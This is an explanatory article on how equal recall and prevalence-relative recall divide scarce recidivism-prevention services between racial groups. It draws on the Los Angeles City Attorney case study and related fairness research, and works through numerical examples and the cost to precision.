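# Equal recall or recall in proportion to prevalence: what each does to recidivism gaps between groups

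## What do recall and prevalence mean in a program that tries to prevent reoffending?

Some public agencies use statistical models to estimate which people with past arrests or jail stays will soon be back in the justice system, then offer help to those most likely to return. Recall is the share of the people who would return that the program reaches, and prevalence is the share of a group who would return. Because there is rarely enough help for everyone, an agency has to decide how to divide it between groups, such as racial or ethnic groups, that differ in prevalence. With equal recall, the program reaches the same share of the people who would return in every group. With recall in proportion to prevalence, it reaches a larger share in groups where returning is more common. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, presented both options to the Los Angeles City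 Attorney's Office. They reasoned that equal recall would leave existing gaps between groups in place, and that recall in proportion to prevalence should close them over time, as long as the help works equally well for everyone.

### Ranking people by risk

Programs that try to prevent reoffending had to choose their clients long before anyone trained a model to do it. Typically, a case manager assesses candidates' risk of reoffending and works out what help they need, according to Chicago Booth's *Can AI Reduce Prison Population?*. A model can automate the risk assessment for thousands of people at once.

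In Johnson County, Kansas, for example, the mental health center's mobile crisis team could contact about 100 people a month. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the county linked records from its jail, police, ambulances and mental health center, and how the researchers used them to build a model predicting who would be booked into jail again within a year. At any given time, about 27,000 people had left the jail in the previous three years and were not back inside. Roughly 8,000 of them were county residents with a history of mental health needs, the people the team wanted to reach. When the researchers tested the model on past records for the wider group, 46% of people with scores in the top 5% went back to jail within the year, compared with 2% of those in the bottom 5%. Of the 100 people with the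 highest scores, 82 went back.

People who call such a program "predictive policing-style" are referring to this kind of ranking. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* defines predictive policing itself as using analytical techniques to find likely targets for police intervention, which can be places, times or people. Only the ranking of people matters here. Speakers at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) said this is the rarer form in police work. One of their examples is Operation LASER, in which the Los Angeles Police Department gave people points for things like a violent crime on their record or a documented gang affiliation, sorted them by total, and told officers to seek out and stop those at the top.

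The program that raised the question of equal or proportional recall also ranked individuals in Los Angeles, but prosecutors ran it and planned social services for the people on the list in place of ordinary sentencing, so the word "policing" can mislead. Other governments are still deciding whether to build similar programs. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative analytics for youth justice* (2026) raises the possibility of using machine learning to help decide what early support to offer children. It describes an advisory panel, set up in early 2026, as one safeguard against bias and the risk of criminalising them.

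### Counting returners

A returner here is a person who would have a new case or jail booking within the prediction window if the program did nothing. The window was six months in Los Angeles and a year in Johnson County. A new case or booking records contact with the justice system, which is a flawed measure of crime.

The condition "if the program did nothing" is needed because help can change whether a person returns to jail. If a woman gets help and stays out, either the help worked or she was never going to return, and her record looks the same in both cases. The Los Angeles program largely avoided this problem because its staff prepared plans in advance but used them only once a person came back with a new case, so returns could be counted. A program that steps in earlier has to estimate who would have returned some other way, for instance by testing the model on past data before anyone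 acts on its predictions.

Prevalence is the share of a group who are returners. Take two groups of equal size, with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Returners | 600 | 400 |
| Non-returners | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Prevalence | 6% | 4% |

The gap between these groups can be stated as a ratio or a difference. The recidivism ratio is one prevalence divided by the other, here 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The recidivism difference is one prevalence minus the other, here 2 percentage points. These measures can move in opposite directions. If prevalence fell to 3% in group A and 1.5% in group B, the difference would shrink to 1.5 points while the ratio grew to 2. A claim that a program "narrows the gap" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

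Suppose the agency has a capacity of 100, meaning it can serve 100 people in one period. It selects 50 people from each group, and 30 of each 50 are returners. Precision is the share of selected people who are returners, so it is 60% in both groups. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of a group's returners whom the program selects. It is 30 out of 600, or 5%, in group A and 30 out of 400, or 7.5%, in group B. Although precision is the same in both groups, a returner in group B is one and a half times as likely to get help as a returner in group A.

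For the population as a whole, precision and recall are tied together:

overall recall = precision × capacity ÷ number of returners

With the numbers above, recall is 0.6 × 100 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, point out that once capacity and the data are fixed, a model that improves precision must also improve recall, and vice versa. An agency that wants to use its places efficiently can therefore aim for either. But the formula doesn't show how the 6% divides between groups. Even a perfect model could fill only 100 places, so with 1,000 returners its recall could not exceed 10%.

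### What selection does to a person

A model can mistakenly select someone who would not have returned (a false positive) or pass over someone who would have (a false negative). Which mistake is worse depends almost entirely on what happens to the people it selects.

In a punitive program, selection brings surveillance, enforcement or a harsher sanction, so the people with the most to complain about are those it flags wrongly. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use, was about these errors. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, reviews the figures. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants high risk but only 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong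 measure. Among defendants rated high risk, 37% of the Black ones and 41% of the white ones did not reoffend, and Northpointe considered the score fair on that basis. Both sides were counting false positives, but ProPublica measured them as a share of the defendants who were not rearrested, and Northpointe as a share of those rated high risk.

In a supportive program, selection is meant to help, so the complaint is about being wrongly left out. A man who receives a service plan he did not need loses little, but one who needed a plan and never got it loses whatever it would have done for him. In *Equitable Algorithms*, Ghani (2020) more generally advised a task force of the US House of Representatives to watch false positives when an intervention punishes and false negatives when it assists.

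Programs don't always sort neatly into punitive and assistive. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind a software tool for auditing models, uses housing inspections as its example of a punitive intervention, since an inspection can end in fines and repair costs. Two years later, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani included housing inspections in San José among their assistive programs, since an inspection protects the people who live in the building. Both descriptions are right, because the same inspection can penalize the landlord and protect the tenant. Other programs that send officials to someone's door can easily be both punitive and assistive too.

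False positives can do harm in a supportive program too. Giving a place to a non-returner takes it from a returner, and a label such as "high risk" can carry stigma. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledged the worry about stigma in Los Angeles but thought the risk was small, partly because staff would not approach people to tell them they were on a list. Their choice of measure also assumed, as they acknowledged, that extra attention from prosecutors would benefit the person who received it. They wanted the office to test this assumption regularly and to review the ethics of the whole project if it proved false.

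### Why recall, when the worry is about people the program misses

If false negatives are the main harm, the obvious measure is the false negative rate, the share of returners whom the program misses. Another is the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who are returners. Either works in a large program, but neither is informative in a very small one, where the false negative rate is close to 100% for every group and the false omission rate is close to each group's prevalence.

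The false negative rate is one minus recall, so in the example it is 95% in group A and 92.5% in group B. The ratio of these rates is about 1.03, which looks nearly equal, even though group B's recall of 7.5% is 1.5 times group A's 5%. Recall in real programs is often even lower. The return rate at the top of Johnson County's list was 82%, or 4.8 times the population rate, which was therefore about 17%. In a group of 27,000, that implies about 4,600 returners, so a single list of 100 would have had recall of a little under 2% and a false negative rate above 98%. When every group's false negative rate is that close to 1, the ratios between them carry almost no information.

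Groups have equal recall exactly when they have equal false negative rates, so for the equal-recall rule, the choice between the two measures only affects how easy the rule is to read. The choice matters more when recall is set in proportion to prevalence. Under that rule, group A's recall must be 1.5 times group B's, which a small program can achieve. But if one group's false negative rate is 92.5%, no program can make another group's rate 1.5 times as high, because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

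The false omission rate has a worse problem, because the agency could not equalize it even with perfect foresight and every place given to group A. Selecting 50 people out of 10,000 in each group barely changes the composition of those who remain, so the rate stays close to prevalence, at 5.7% in group A and 3.7% in group B. If group A instead received all 100 places and every one went to a returner, it would still have 500 returners among 9,900 unselected people, or about 5.1%, against 4% in group B. The rate is therefore not much use as a fairness target. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest in the textbook chapter that a program that cannot serve everyone in need ask the more modest question of whether it at least serves each group in line with that group's need. Comparing recall across groups shows whether it does.

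### Equality of opportunity

The idea that recall should be equal comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their leading example is a bank. They wanted an alternative to demographic parity, the requirement that a lender approve the same share of applicants in every group, which they thought failed twice over. A bank could satisfy it by lending to good risks in one group and careless picks in another, so long as the percentages matched. And if repayment rates differ between groups, parity forbids even a bank with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who will repay. Their replacement, "equal opportunity", looks only at people who would repay and requires that they have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. With returners in place of repayers, the condition reads:

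P(selected | returner, group A) = P(selected | returner, group B)

This is equal recall, but two things change when it is applied to a social service program instead of a bank. Hardt and colleagues thought of the outcome as the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, so their criterion protects people who have in some sense earned the benefit. In the program, the outcome is returning to jail, which is a misfortune, and people who return have a claim to help because they need it.

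The other change is scarcity. Part of the appeal of equal opportunity was that a perfect predictor satisfies it whenever the decision-maker can say yes to everyone who qualifies, so improving the model also helps make decisions fairer. An agency with 100 places and 1,000 returners can't say yes to everyone who qualifies, and even with a perfect model, it has to choose which 100 to take. It could take them all from group B without making any prediction errors. In a program this small, accuracy alone won't produce equal recall, so someone has to impose it as a rule.

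In the two-group example, an agency that imposed equal recall and still reached 60 returners would reach 36 in group A and 24 in group B, which is 6% of the returners in each group. Group A gets more of the help because it has more returners, but a returner has the same chance of getting help in either group. It is hard to object to this as a way to share out a scarce benefit on a single occasion.

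Equal recall doesn't take into account why group A had more returners to begin with, or what happens to the two groups afterwards. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that any test like theirs, which uses only the statistics of outcomes, predictions and group membership, is limited because situations that call for different intuitions about fairness can produce identical statistics. Ghani listed several things people might mean by fair lending. One was an equal chance of a loan for those who should get one, and another was that lending should reduce the racial gap in home ownership. He warned that not everything on the list can hold at once. The textbook chapter suggests that the people running a program may want to go beyond equal recall if they attribute the difference in prevalence to social or historical inequities. Its rule of thumb is recall in proportion to prevalence, though it acknowledges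 that no theory identifies that rule as the right one. Group A started with 50% more returners than group B. Does helping the same share of each group's returners leave that inequality as it was?

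## How does each rule decide who is selected?

Whether equal recall changes the inequality between groups A and B depends on how many returners the agency reaches in each group. For the Los Angeles program, Rodolfa and colleagues wrote Algorithm 1, which determines these numbers under both rules. It ranks the people in each group by risk and finds how far down each list the agency should go.

### Algorithm 1

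The agency runs Algorithm 1 on a past period for which it already knows who returned. The first steps are the same for both rules. The agency counts the people and the returners in each group, which gives the group's prevalence. It sorts each group by risk score, highest first, breaking ties at random. Then it goes down each list and records the recall at each person, meaning the share of the group's returners found so far.

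Take a miniature version of the two groups. Each has 100 people, with 6 returners in group A and 4 in group B, and the program has 8 places. The lists might begin like this:

| Position on list | A: returned? | A: running recall | B: returned? | B: running recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 17% | yes | 25% |
| 2 | yes | 33% | no | 25% |
| 3 | no | 33% | no | 25% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | yes | 50% |
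| 5 | no | 50% | no | 50% |
| 6 | yes | 67% | no | 50% |

For equal recall, the agency merges the lists in order of running recall, lowest first, and takes people from the top until the places run out. If two people have the same running recall, the one higher on their own group's list goes first. The merged list starts with A's first person at 17%, then B's first three at 25%, then A's second and third at 33%. The last two places go to the fourth person from each group, both at 50%. The program selects 4 people from each group and reaches half of the returners in both, 3 of 6 in A and 2 of 4 in B.

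For the prevalence-relative rule, the agency picks a reference group and divides every group's prevalence by the reference group's:

r_g = P_g ÷ P_ref

With B as the reference group, the target ratio r is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The agency starts with a low recall target for B and multiplies it by each group's ratio to get that group's recall limit. It then selects people in order from each group's list, as far down as the limit allows. If places are left over, it raises B's target slightly and repeats the process. When B's target is 25%, A's limit is 37.5%, and the agency selects three people from each group, because a fourth would bring either group's recall to 50%. This leaves two places empty. When B's target reaches 34%, A's limit is 51%, which allows two more people from A, so the final selection is five people from A and three from B.

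Actual recall is then 50% in A and 25% in B, a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5. With so few returners, selecting one more raises recall by about 17 percentage points in A or 25 in B, so the agency can't get closer to 1.5 without changing the number of places. With 600 returners in A and 400 in B, each one would change recall by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

An agency with a flexible budget can set its target recall first and let that determine the list sizes. It can then add people from underserved groups without taking a place from anyone else, as Rodolfa and colleagues point out in their textbook chapter.

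The search works because adding people to a list never removes a returner already found, so recall can only rise or stay level as the list gets longer. As the agency raises its target, the lists grow until they fill the places. Rodolfa and colleagues, who studied four public programs, note that only one set of list sizes equalizes recall for a given total, apart from ties. The agency can either move the cut-offs or rescale the scores and get the same result, provided it keeps the ranking within each group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that group cut-offs can always use up capacity exactly if a lottery decides among people tied at the cut-off. Precision is harder to equalize this way because it can go up or down as a list gets longer.

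Under the prevalence-relative rule, once a program reaches every returner in group A, it can't raise recall in group B above 67% without breaking the ratio. Only a program with room for most returners would reach this limit.

When the agency draws up its real list, it doesn't yet know who will return, so it can't calculate running recall. Instead, it uses the list sizes from the most recent period with complete outcomes. If those were 120 people from A and 80 from B, it selects the 120 people in A and the 80 in B with the highest scores today. With a one-year prediction window, a list made in January 2026 can use the ranking from January 2025 at the latest. Reusing list sizes instead of score cut-offs at least guarantees that the new lists fit the program's capacity.

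### How the returners reached divide between groups

The procedure hides a simple formula. If group g has N_g people and prevalence p_g, it has N_g × p_g returners, and the program reaches

returners reached in group g = recall_g × N_g × p_g

Under equal recall, recall_g is the same for every group, so the number of returners the program reaches in each group is proportional to N_g × p_g. Under the prevalence-relative rule, recall_g is proportional to p_g, so that number is proportional to N_g × p_g². Prevalence is squared because a group where returning is more common has more returners to reach, and the program reaches a larger share of them.

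Suppose the full-sized groups have 10,000 people each, with prevalences of 6% in A and 4% in B, and the program reaches 100 returners in total. Equal recall reaches 10% of the returners in each group, which is 60 people in A and 40 in B. Under the prevalence-relative rule, the weights are 10,000 × 0.06² = 36 for A and 10,000 × 0.04² = 16 for B. Group A's share is 36 ÷ 52, so the program reaches about 69 returners in A and 31 in B, or 11.5% and 7.7% of each group's returners. That is about 9 more returners in A and 9 fewer in B than under equal recall.

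A group with higher prevalence doesn't necessarily get most of the help. If group B had 30,000 people, it would make up 67 of the 100 returners reached under equal recall and still 57 under the prevalence-relative rule.

To turn returners reached into places, divide by precision:

places needed in group g = returners reached in group g ÷ precision_g

If half of the people selected in each group are returners, equal recall gives group A 120 places and group B 80, while the prevalence-relative rule gives them about 138 and 62. If precision in group B is only 40%, reaching the same 40 returners takes 100 places, and equal recall needs 220 places in total. An agency with 200 places would have to shorten both lists, lowering recall to about 9%. Both rules therefore set each group's share of the returners reached, but the model's precision determines how many places each group gets and how many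 returners the program reaches in total.

### A single cut-off and equal selection rates

The agency could also ignore groups and select the 200 people with the highest scores, or select the same share of each group. The table compares these options with the two recall rules, holding precision at 50% in both groups so that only the division of places changes.

| | Places, A / B | Returners reached, A / B | Recall, A / B |
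|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 120 / 80 | 60 / 40 | 10% / 10% |
| Prevalence-relative | 138 / 62 | 69 / 31 | 11.5% / 7.7% |
| Equal selection rates | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 8.3% / 12.5% |
| Single cut-off, more high scores in A | 160 / 40 | 80 / 20 | 13.3% / 5% |
| Single cut-off, more high scores in B | 80 / 120 | 40 / 60 | 6.7% / 15% |

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, are the rule that Hardt and colleagues rejected for lending. Here, as in the earlier example with 50 people from each group, this rule favors returners in group B, while the prevalence-relative rule favors returners in the other group. When precision is the same in every group, a person's chance of selection doesn't depend on their group's prevalence under equal selection rates, is proportional to prevalence under equal recall, and is proportional to the square of prevalence under the prevalence-relative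 rule.

A single cut-off does not fix how recall compares between groups, so it needs two rows. Recall is the share of a group's returners who score above the cut-off, which depends on how well the model can identify them. If the agency holds long, detailed records on one group, some of its members will get very high scores. Returners in a group with thinner records may all get middling scores below the cut-off, and the program will miss them even if there are more of them.

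Real scores have produced both patterns. Rodolfa and colleagues report that the COMPAS risk score's false negative rate was about twice as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, so recall was higher for Black defendants. The pattern was reversed in Johnson County, where they report that the model would have selected white returners at a 50% higher rate than non-white returners.

They also plotted, for each racial and ethnic group, the share of returners above each possible cut-off against the share of non-returners above it. The curves looked much alike near the top of the score range, but that didn't guarantee equal recall, because the same cut-off can fall at a different point on each group's curve.

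*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when prevalences differ and precision is equal across groups, either the false positive rates or the false negative rates must be unequal. In the example, equal recall means that the false positive rates differ. The program selects 60 of the 9,400 non-returners in group A and 40 of the 9,600 in group B, so a non-returner in A is about one and a half times as likely to be selected. This difference is probably tolerable in a supportive program.

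The case for a single cut-off is that it holds everyone to the same standard and, if the scores are accurate, reaches the most returners. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove a version of this for bail decisions. They show that a single cut-off maximizes immediate utility, which they define as the benefit of preventing violent crime minus the cost of detention. They call it immediate because it leaves out long-term effects, which are the purpose of the prevalence-relative rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also defends single cut-offs, but lists scarce resources as one reason policymakers might depart from them and put some groups first.

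An agency could try to narrow the difference in recall while keeping a single cut-off. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose choosing the cut-off that minimizes a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the largest difference in recall between groups. If that cut-off would select more people than the program can serve, the agency uses the stricter one that fits its capacity. In their experiments, capacity alone determined the cut-off in more than 80% of configurations, and the weight on the recall difference then had no effect. Their example of a restrictive limit was 25% of the population. Johnson County's outreach team could contact little more than 1% of its target population each month, so the weight would almost never matter there.

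Another option is to draw lots among a larger group at the top of the ranking. In one project with 150 places, Rodolfa and colleagues found large differences in precision by age and race among the top 150 people, but much smaller ones among the top 1,000, where precision was only a little lower. They suggested picking 150 of those 1,000 at random. This avoids group cut-offs, but it doesn't let the agency set a target for each group's recall.

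### The cost of equalizing recall

Setting recall by group can mean reaching far fewer returners when the model knows much more about one group than another. Suppose two equally large groups have the same prevalence, so both rules require equal recall. Half of the people selected from the first group are returners, but only a tenth of those selected from the second, however many are selected. With 200 places, the agency must give about 167 to the second group and 33 to the first. It reaches about 17 returners in each group, or about 33 in total, when it could have reached 100 by giving every place to the first group.

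Bachmat and Livni Navon prove in general that when prevalences are equal, equal recall gives at least as many places per person to the group in which the model identifies fewer high-risk people. In the extreme case, nearly every place goes to people about whom the model has almost no information, and there is no limit to how much the program can lose. They propose instead measuring each group's recall as a share of the returners the program could reach if it gave that group every place. In the example those maximums are 100 and 20, so each group gets 100 places and the program reaches 50 + 10 = 60 returners. With two groups, this version always reaches at least half as many returners as the best unconstrained choice.

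That is a theoretical worst case, and the measured effects on precision have so far been tiny. Rodolfa and colleagues set list sizes using one period's outcomes, applied them to a later period, and repeated this over several periods in each of their four programs. In Johnson County, a single list of 500 people had 40–100% higher recall for white people than for Black people, and separate list sizes made recall nearly equal. Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programs.

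They suspect that small programs lose less precision by equalizing recall. When an agency can serve only the very top of the ranking, the people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to return as those just above it, so swapping some of them barely changes how many of the people selected would return. They expect larger losses in programs that go deeper into the ranking, or where the data predict one group's outcomes much better than another's. The second condition is the one in Bachmat and Livni Navon's proof, so an agency should check precision within each group before assuming that equal recall will reduce overall precision only slightly.

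### Small groups and changing prevalence

List sizes based on past results are least reliable for small groups. If 80 people from group B each have an even chance of returning, between 35 and 45 of them will return about three times in four, which puts recall between roughly 9% and 11%. In a group a tenth the size, with 8 places on the list and 40 returners in total, between 3 and 5 of those listed will return about as often, which puts recall between 7.5% and 12.5%. The agency would then be basing next year's list size for that group largely on chance.

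Rodolfa and colleagues had this problem in Johnson County, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of each period's population. Separate list sizes generally helped, but the ratio of Hispanic to white recall varied much more between periods than the ratio of Black to white recall. The problem was worst when they also chose a separate model for each group. They think that choosing the best of many models using so few people made its precision look higher than it was, which would have led the agency to reserve too few places for the group. When they resampled the data to increase the Hispanic share, separate models did as well as a single model once the share passed about 20%.

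Prevalence also changes, and the prevalence-relative rule is more sensitive to an outdated figure because it squares prevalence. Suppose prevalence rises from 4% to 5% in group B and stays at 6% in group A. B's proper share of the returners reached then rises from 40% to 45% under equal recall, and from 31% to 41% under the prevalence-relative rule. If an agency kept using the old figure, B's share would fall short by about twice as much under the prevalence-relative rule.

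A program that keeps people from returning to jail also distorts the records used for the next selection. If help keeps 20 of group A's 600 expected returners out of jail and the agency doesn't add them back to the count, the agency will underestimate A's prevalence and give the group a smaller share of the help next time.

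## What happened when both rules were tried on Los Angeles data?

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanors, and it sees some people repeatedly. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers and the office's staff built a risk model for these people and used Algorithm 1 to compare ways of dividing social services among them.

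### Plans prepared in advance

The office had recently created a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit because it thought ordinary prosecution was doing too little for people who kept returning on minor charges. The unit wanted to connect them with social services instead of sentencing them in the usual way. A prosecutor might divert the case, offer a plea agreement with conditions, or delay sentencing.

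Choosing well requires someone to read the person's case history and work out which services might help. Prosecutors rarely had time for this because caseloads were heavy, some records were on paper, and decisions on cases came soon after booking. The unit therefore chose to write plans beforehand for people who were likely to return, and to use a plan only if the person came back with a new case. It could not do this for everyone with a record, so it needed a ranking. The researchers settled on 150 people, a workload the staff could probably manage.

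The office gave the researchers records of bookings, charges, court appearances and demographics for cases between 1995 and 2017. The case system didn't give each person a single identification number across cases, so the researchers used software to match records by name, date of birth, address and, where available, driver's license and state identification numbers. The software linked 2,456,365 cases to 1,531,534 people. The model covered only people with more than one earlier case or booking, who were far more likely than others to return.

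A person counted as a returner if they had at least one new jail booking or City Attorney case within six months. This is a poor measure of crime, but Rodolfa and colleagues argue that it suits this program, because a plan becomes useful when its subject returns to the City Attorney's Office, whether or not they are guilty. The fit isn't perfect, because a booking can presumably end without a case there, for instance if the charge is a felony, and then the plan would go unused.

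### The 150 people with the highest scores

The researchers trained many models and judged each by how many of the 150 people it ranked highest returned. They trained each model only on data from before a given date, tested it on the following six months, and repeated this every six months from January 2012 to January 2017. Many of the models had a precision of 70–80%. They picked a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, because it did well and its results were stable over time.

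On January 1, 2017, 415,614 people were eligible for the program, and 18,374 of them (4.4%) returned over the next six months. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 (73%) returned, compared with about seven expected in a random group of 150. The most useful predictors included age, age at first arrest, the number of recent offenses and the time since the last contact with the system.

Models sometimes do well on old data because information from the future has slipped in, for example through an event with the wrong date. To rule this out, the researchers made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had any records from those months. When the office sent the records in 2018, the researchers found that 104 of the 150 people (69%) had returned.

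The ranking worked, but the program was tiny compared with the number of returners. The list of 150 people included 109 returners, about 0.6% of the total, and a perfect list would have reached only 0.8%. Recall in Los Angeles is therefore about 1% or less under every option, and we can learn much only from the ratios between groups.

With the single cut-off, recall was similar for Black and white people but considerably lower for Hispanic people and for people whose race or ethnicity was unknown. The recall targets that the researchers later set in proportion to prevalence imply that Hispanic people in this population returned about 1.2 times as often as white people, and Black people about 1.6 times as often. A lower rate of return therefore doesn't explain the lower recall for Hispanic people. Rodolfa and colleagues list reconciling records among the places where bias can enter a project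 like this, but they don't trace why the model missed Hispanic returners in particular.

### Adding places or moving them

The researchers gave the office four alternatives to the single cut-off. It could apply either rule by adding people to the original 150 or by dividing the same 150 places differently.

| | Places | Returners reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 150 | 109 | White 0.66%, best-served group 0.81%, Hispanic lower |
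| Equal recall, larger program | 218 | about 149 | About 0.81% in every group |
| Prevalence-relative, larger program | 228 | not given | Black 1.04%, Hispanic 0.80%, white 0.66% |
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | 106 | About 0.58% in every group |
| Prevalence-relative, same size | 150 | 106 | In the ratio 1.6 (Black) to 1.2 (Hispanic) to 1 (white) |

The published figures are the numbers of places, the precision of the 150-place lists and the recall in the larger programs. The other figures follow from them by simple arithmetic.

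In the larger programs, everyone on the original list keeps their place. For equal recall, the office would add people from the other groups until each group's recall was as close as possible to 0.81%, the highest of any group under the single cut-off, which would take 68 more plans. For the prevalence-relative rule, it would keep white recall at 0.66% and raise the other groups' recall in proportion to their prevalence, which would take 78 more. Either way, the staff would have about 50% more work.

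If recall reached 0.81% in every group, the 68 extra plans for equal recall would reach about 40 more returners, a precision of roughly 59%. This is lower than the 73% at the top of the ranking but still about 13 times the rate in the population. Adding plans may also be the easier option to agree on. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) observe in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that adding resources for groups that are losing out is often easier than asking other groups to accept less.

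If the office can't go beyond 150 plans, some people have to lose their places. Precision fell from 72.7% to 70.7% under both rules, which means three fewer returners among the 150 people chosen. The model's results varied by more than that from one half-year to the next, when the number of returners on the list made with a single cut-off fell from 109 to 104.

Both rules selected many more Hispanic people than the single cut-off did, but they took those places from different groups. Equal recall selected fewer Black people than the single cut-off, even though Black people had the highest prevalence of the three groups. With 106 returners selected, equalizing recall puts it at about 0.58% in every group. Under the single cut-off, recall was already 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest recall, probably Black people. Because the total number of people selected was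 fixed, raising Hispanic recall meant lowering recall for both other groups.

The prevalence-relative rule selected about as many Black people as the single cut-off had. Since the total stayed at 150, most of the extra places for Hispanic people presumably came from white people. This is arguably the most important difference between the two lists, and an office would miss it if it heard only that both rules lowered precision by two points.

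The researchers seem to have chosen the list sizes and measured the two-point figure on the same six months, since the 72.7% is the 109 out of 150 from the first half of 2017. List sizes chosen this way balance recall almost perfectly because they fit outcomes that have already happened. In real use, the office would have to apply them to a later period, where recall would be less balanced and precision could be higher or lower.

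Rodolfa and colleagues treated the final choice as a policy decision and describe detailed conversations with the office about its goals and the limits of the data. They don't report which option the office preferred.

### The claim about long-run gaps

The researchers included the prevalence-relative rule because they expected it to reduce disparities over time. They wrote that equal recall would improve outcomes proportionally across groups but "wouldn't serve to counteract existing disparities". Recall relative to prevalence would improve outcomes faster in the groups with the highest recidivism, "ideally resulting in equal recidivism rate across groups over time".

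Suppose the help works for the same share of the returners it reaches in every group. If the program reaches the same share of each group's returners, it cuts each group's returns by the same percentage, and the ratio between groups doesn't change. If it reaches a larger share in groups with higher prevalence, their returns fall by a larger percentage and the ratio shrinks.

Rodolfa and colleagues inferred this rather than measuring it. They ran no multi-year simulation, and they had no outcomes from the program because the office was still exploring how to use the model in its daily work. They also said that someone would need to check the assumption of equal effectiveness. When Ghani, one of the researchers, told Congress about the project in February 2020, he called it preliminary and said that the system had "the potential" to produce equitable outcomes across racial groups.

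The program's small size is also a problem for the claim. Even if plans kept all 106 returners on an adjusted list from ever coming back, and nothing else changed, the share of the eligible population who return in six months would fall only from 4.42% to 4.40%. Any effect on the gap between groups would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between half-years, so a program of this size could run for years without showing whether the claim was right.

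If the 0.81% under the single cut-off was indeed Black people's recall, the unadjusted list reached a larger share of Black returners than of white ones. By the same reasoning, it would then have narrowed the ratio between Black and white recidivism very slightly, while equal recall would have left the ratio unchanged. An office mainly concerned with the gap between Black and white people would therefore have done better to keep the unadjusted list than to equalize recall with 150 places. Equalizing recall would still have helped Hispanic people, whom the unadjusted list served worst.

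### What became of the program

The office's later public accounts mention the unit but not the model. On its *Criminal Justice* web page about alternatives to prosecution, the Los Angeles City Attorney's office credits the unit with creating several projects and names one, LA DOOR, which offers addiction treatment, mental health care, housing and other services. In *A Los Angeles prosecutor tries to keep addicts out of court* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), a columnist describes visiting LA DOOR at the invitation of Jamie Larson, who directed the unit and co-wrote the case study.

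LA DOOR has the same aim as the prepared plans but finds people differently. Its teams visit five "hotspot" locations, one each working day, and offer services to people there, usually before the police are involved. It also takes some people after an arrest, in place of a charge. Neither recall rule has an obvious use here, because the program finds most of its clients by visiting these locations and has no ranked list to divide.

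The office gave a fuller account in April 2024, in reply to a City Council request for data on all of its programs for preventing crime or keeping cases out of court. The reply, Los Angeles City Attorney's *Existing Programs and Data Within the Office of the City Attorney* (2024), has 15 numbered entries. The office mentions neither a risk model nor prepared plans for people at high risk of returning, though such plans would have belonged on the list. The most similar program is for young adults charged with gang-related misdemeanors. A nonprofit writes an individual plan for each person after they plead guilty or no contest, so nobody has to predict who will return.

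There is no public evidence that anyone in Los Angeles got a plan because of either recall rule, and neither the office nor the researchers appear to have published an evaluation of the prepared plans. The office may still have tried the model for a while and stopped, or used it without counting it as a program.

The outcome data that the office did give the council wouldn't settle the matter. For LA DOOR, the Los Angeles City Attorney reports more than 160 diversion participants between 2018 and 2023 and the services they used, but not how many reoffended. For two other programs, it reports that 5% of the people who finished went on to reoffend. People who finish a program are likely to differ from those who refuse or drop out, so without a comparison group the 5% can't show that the programs worked. The office also didn't break the figure down by race, so it can't be used to measure racial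 gaps.

### Is the cost usually this small?

The finding about precision has held up best since 2020. Three returners out of 150, in one city and one half-year, could easily have been luck. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in four other settings in their follow-up study, testing only equal recall.

| | Selected | How common the outcome was | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
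| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | 500 people | 12% returned to jail within a year | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San José | 500 of about 4,500 properties | 43% had a violation | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | 25% did not return to school | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
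| Classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | 24% missed their funding goal | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The first three grew out of work with public agencies. The fourth was an exercise on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations. The researchers added it so that others could check their results.

The researchers set the list sizes on one period and tested them on a later one, so these results don't share the weakness of the Los Angeles figures. The researchers used between five and ten test periods in each setting.

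Without any adjustment, the gaps in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County, where recall was higher for white people, to 250% in El Salvador. Equalizing recall changed average precision by less than one percentage point in every setting, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84). With so few test periods, a small real loss in precision could have gone undetected, but these results make a loss as large as the gaps in recall hard to believe.

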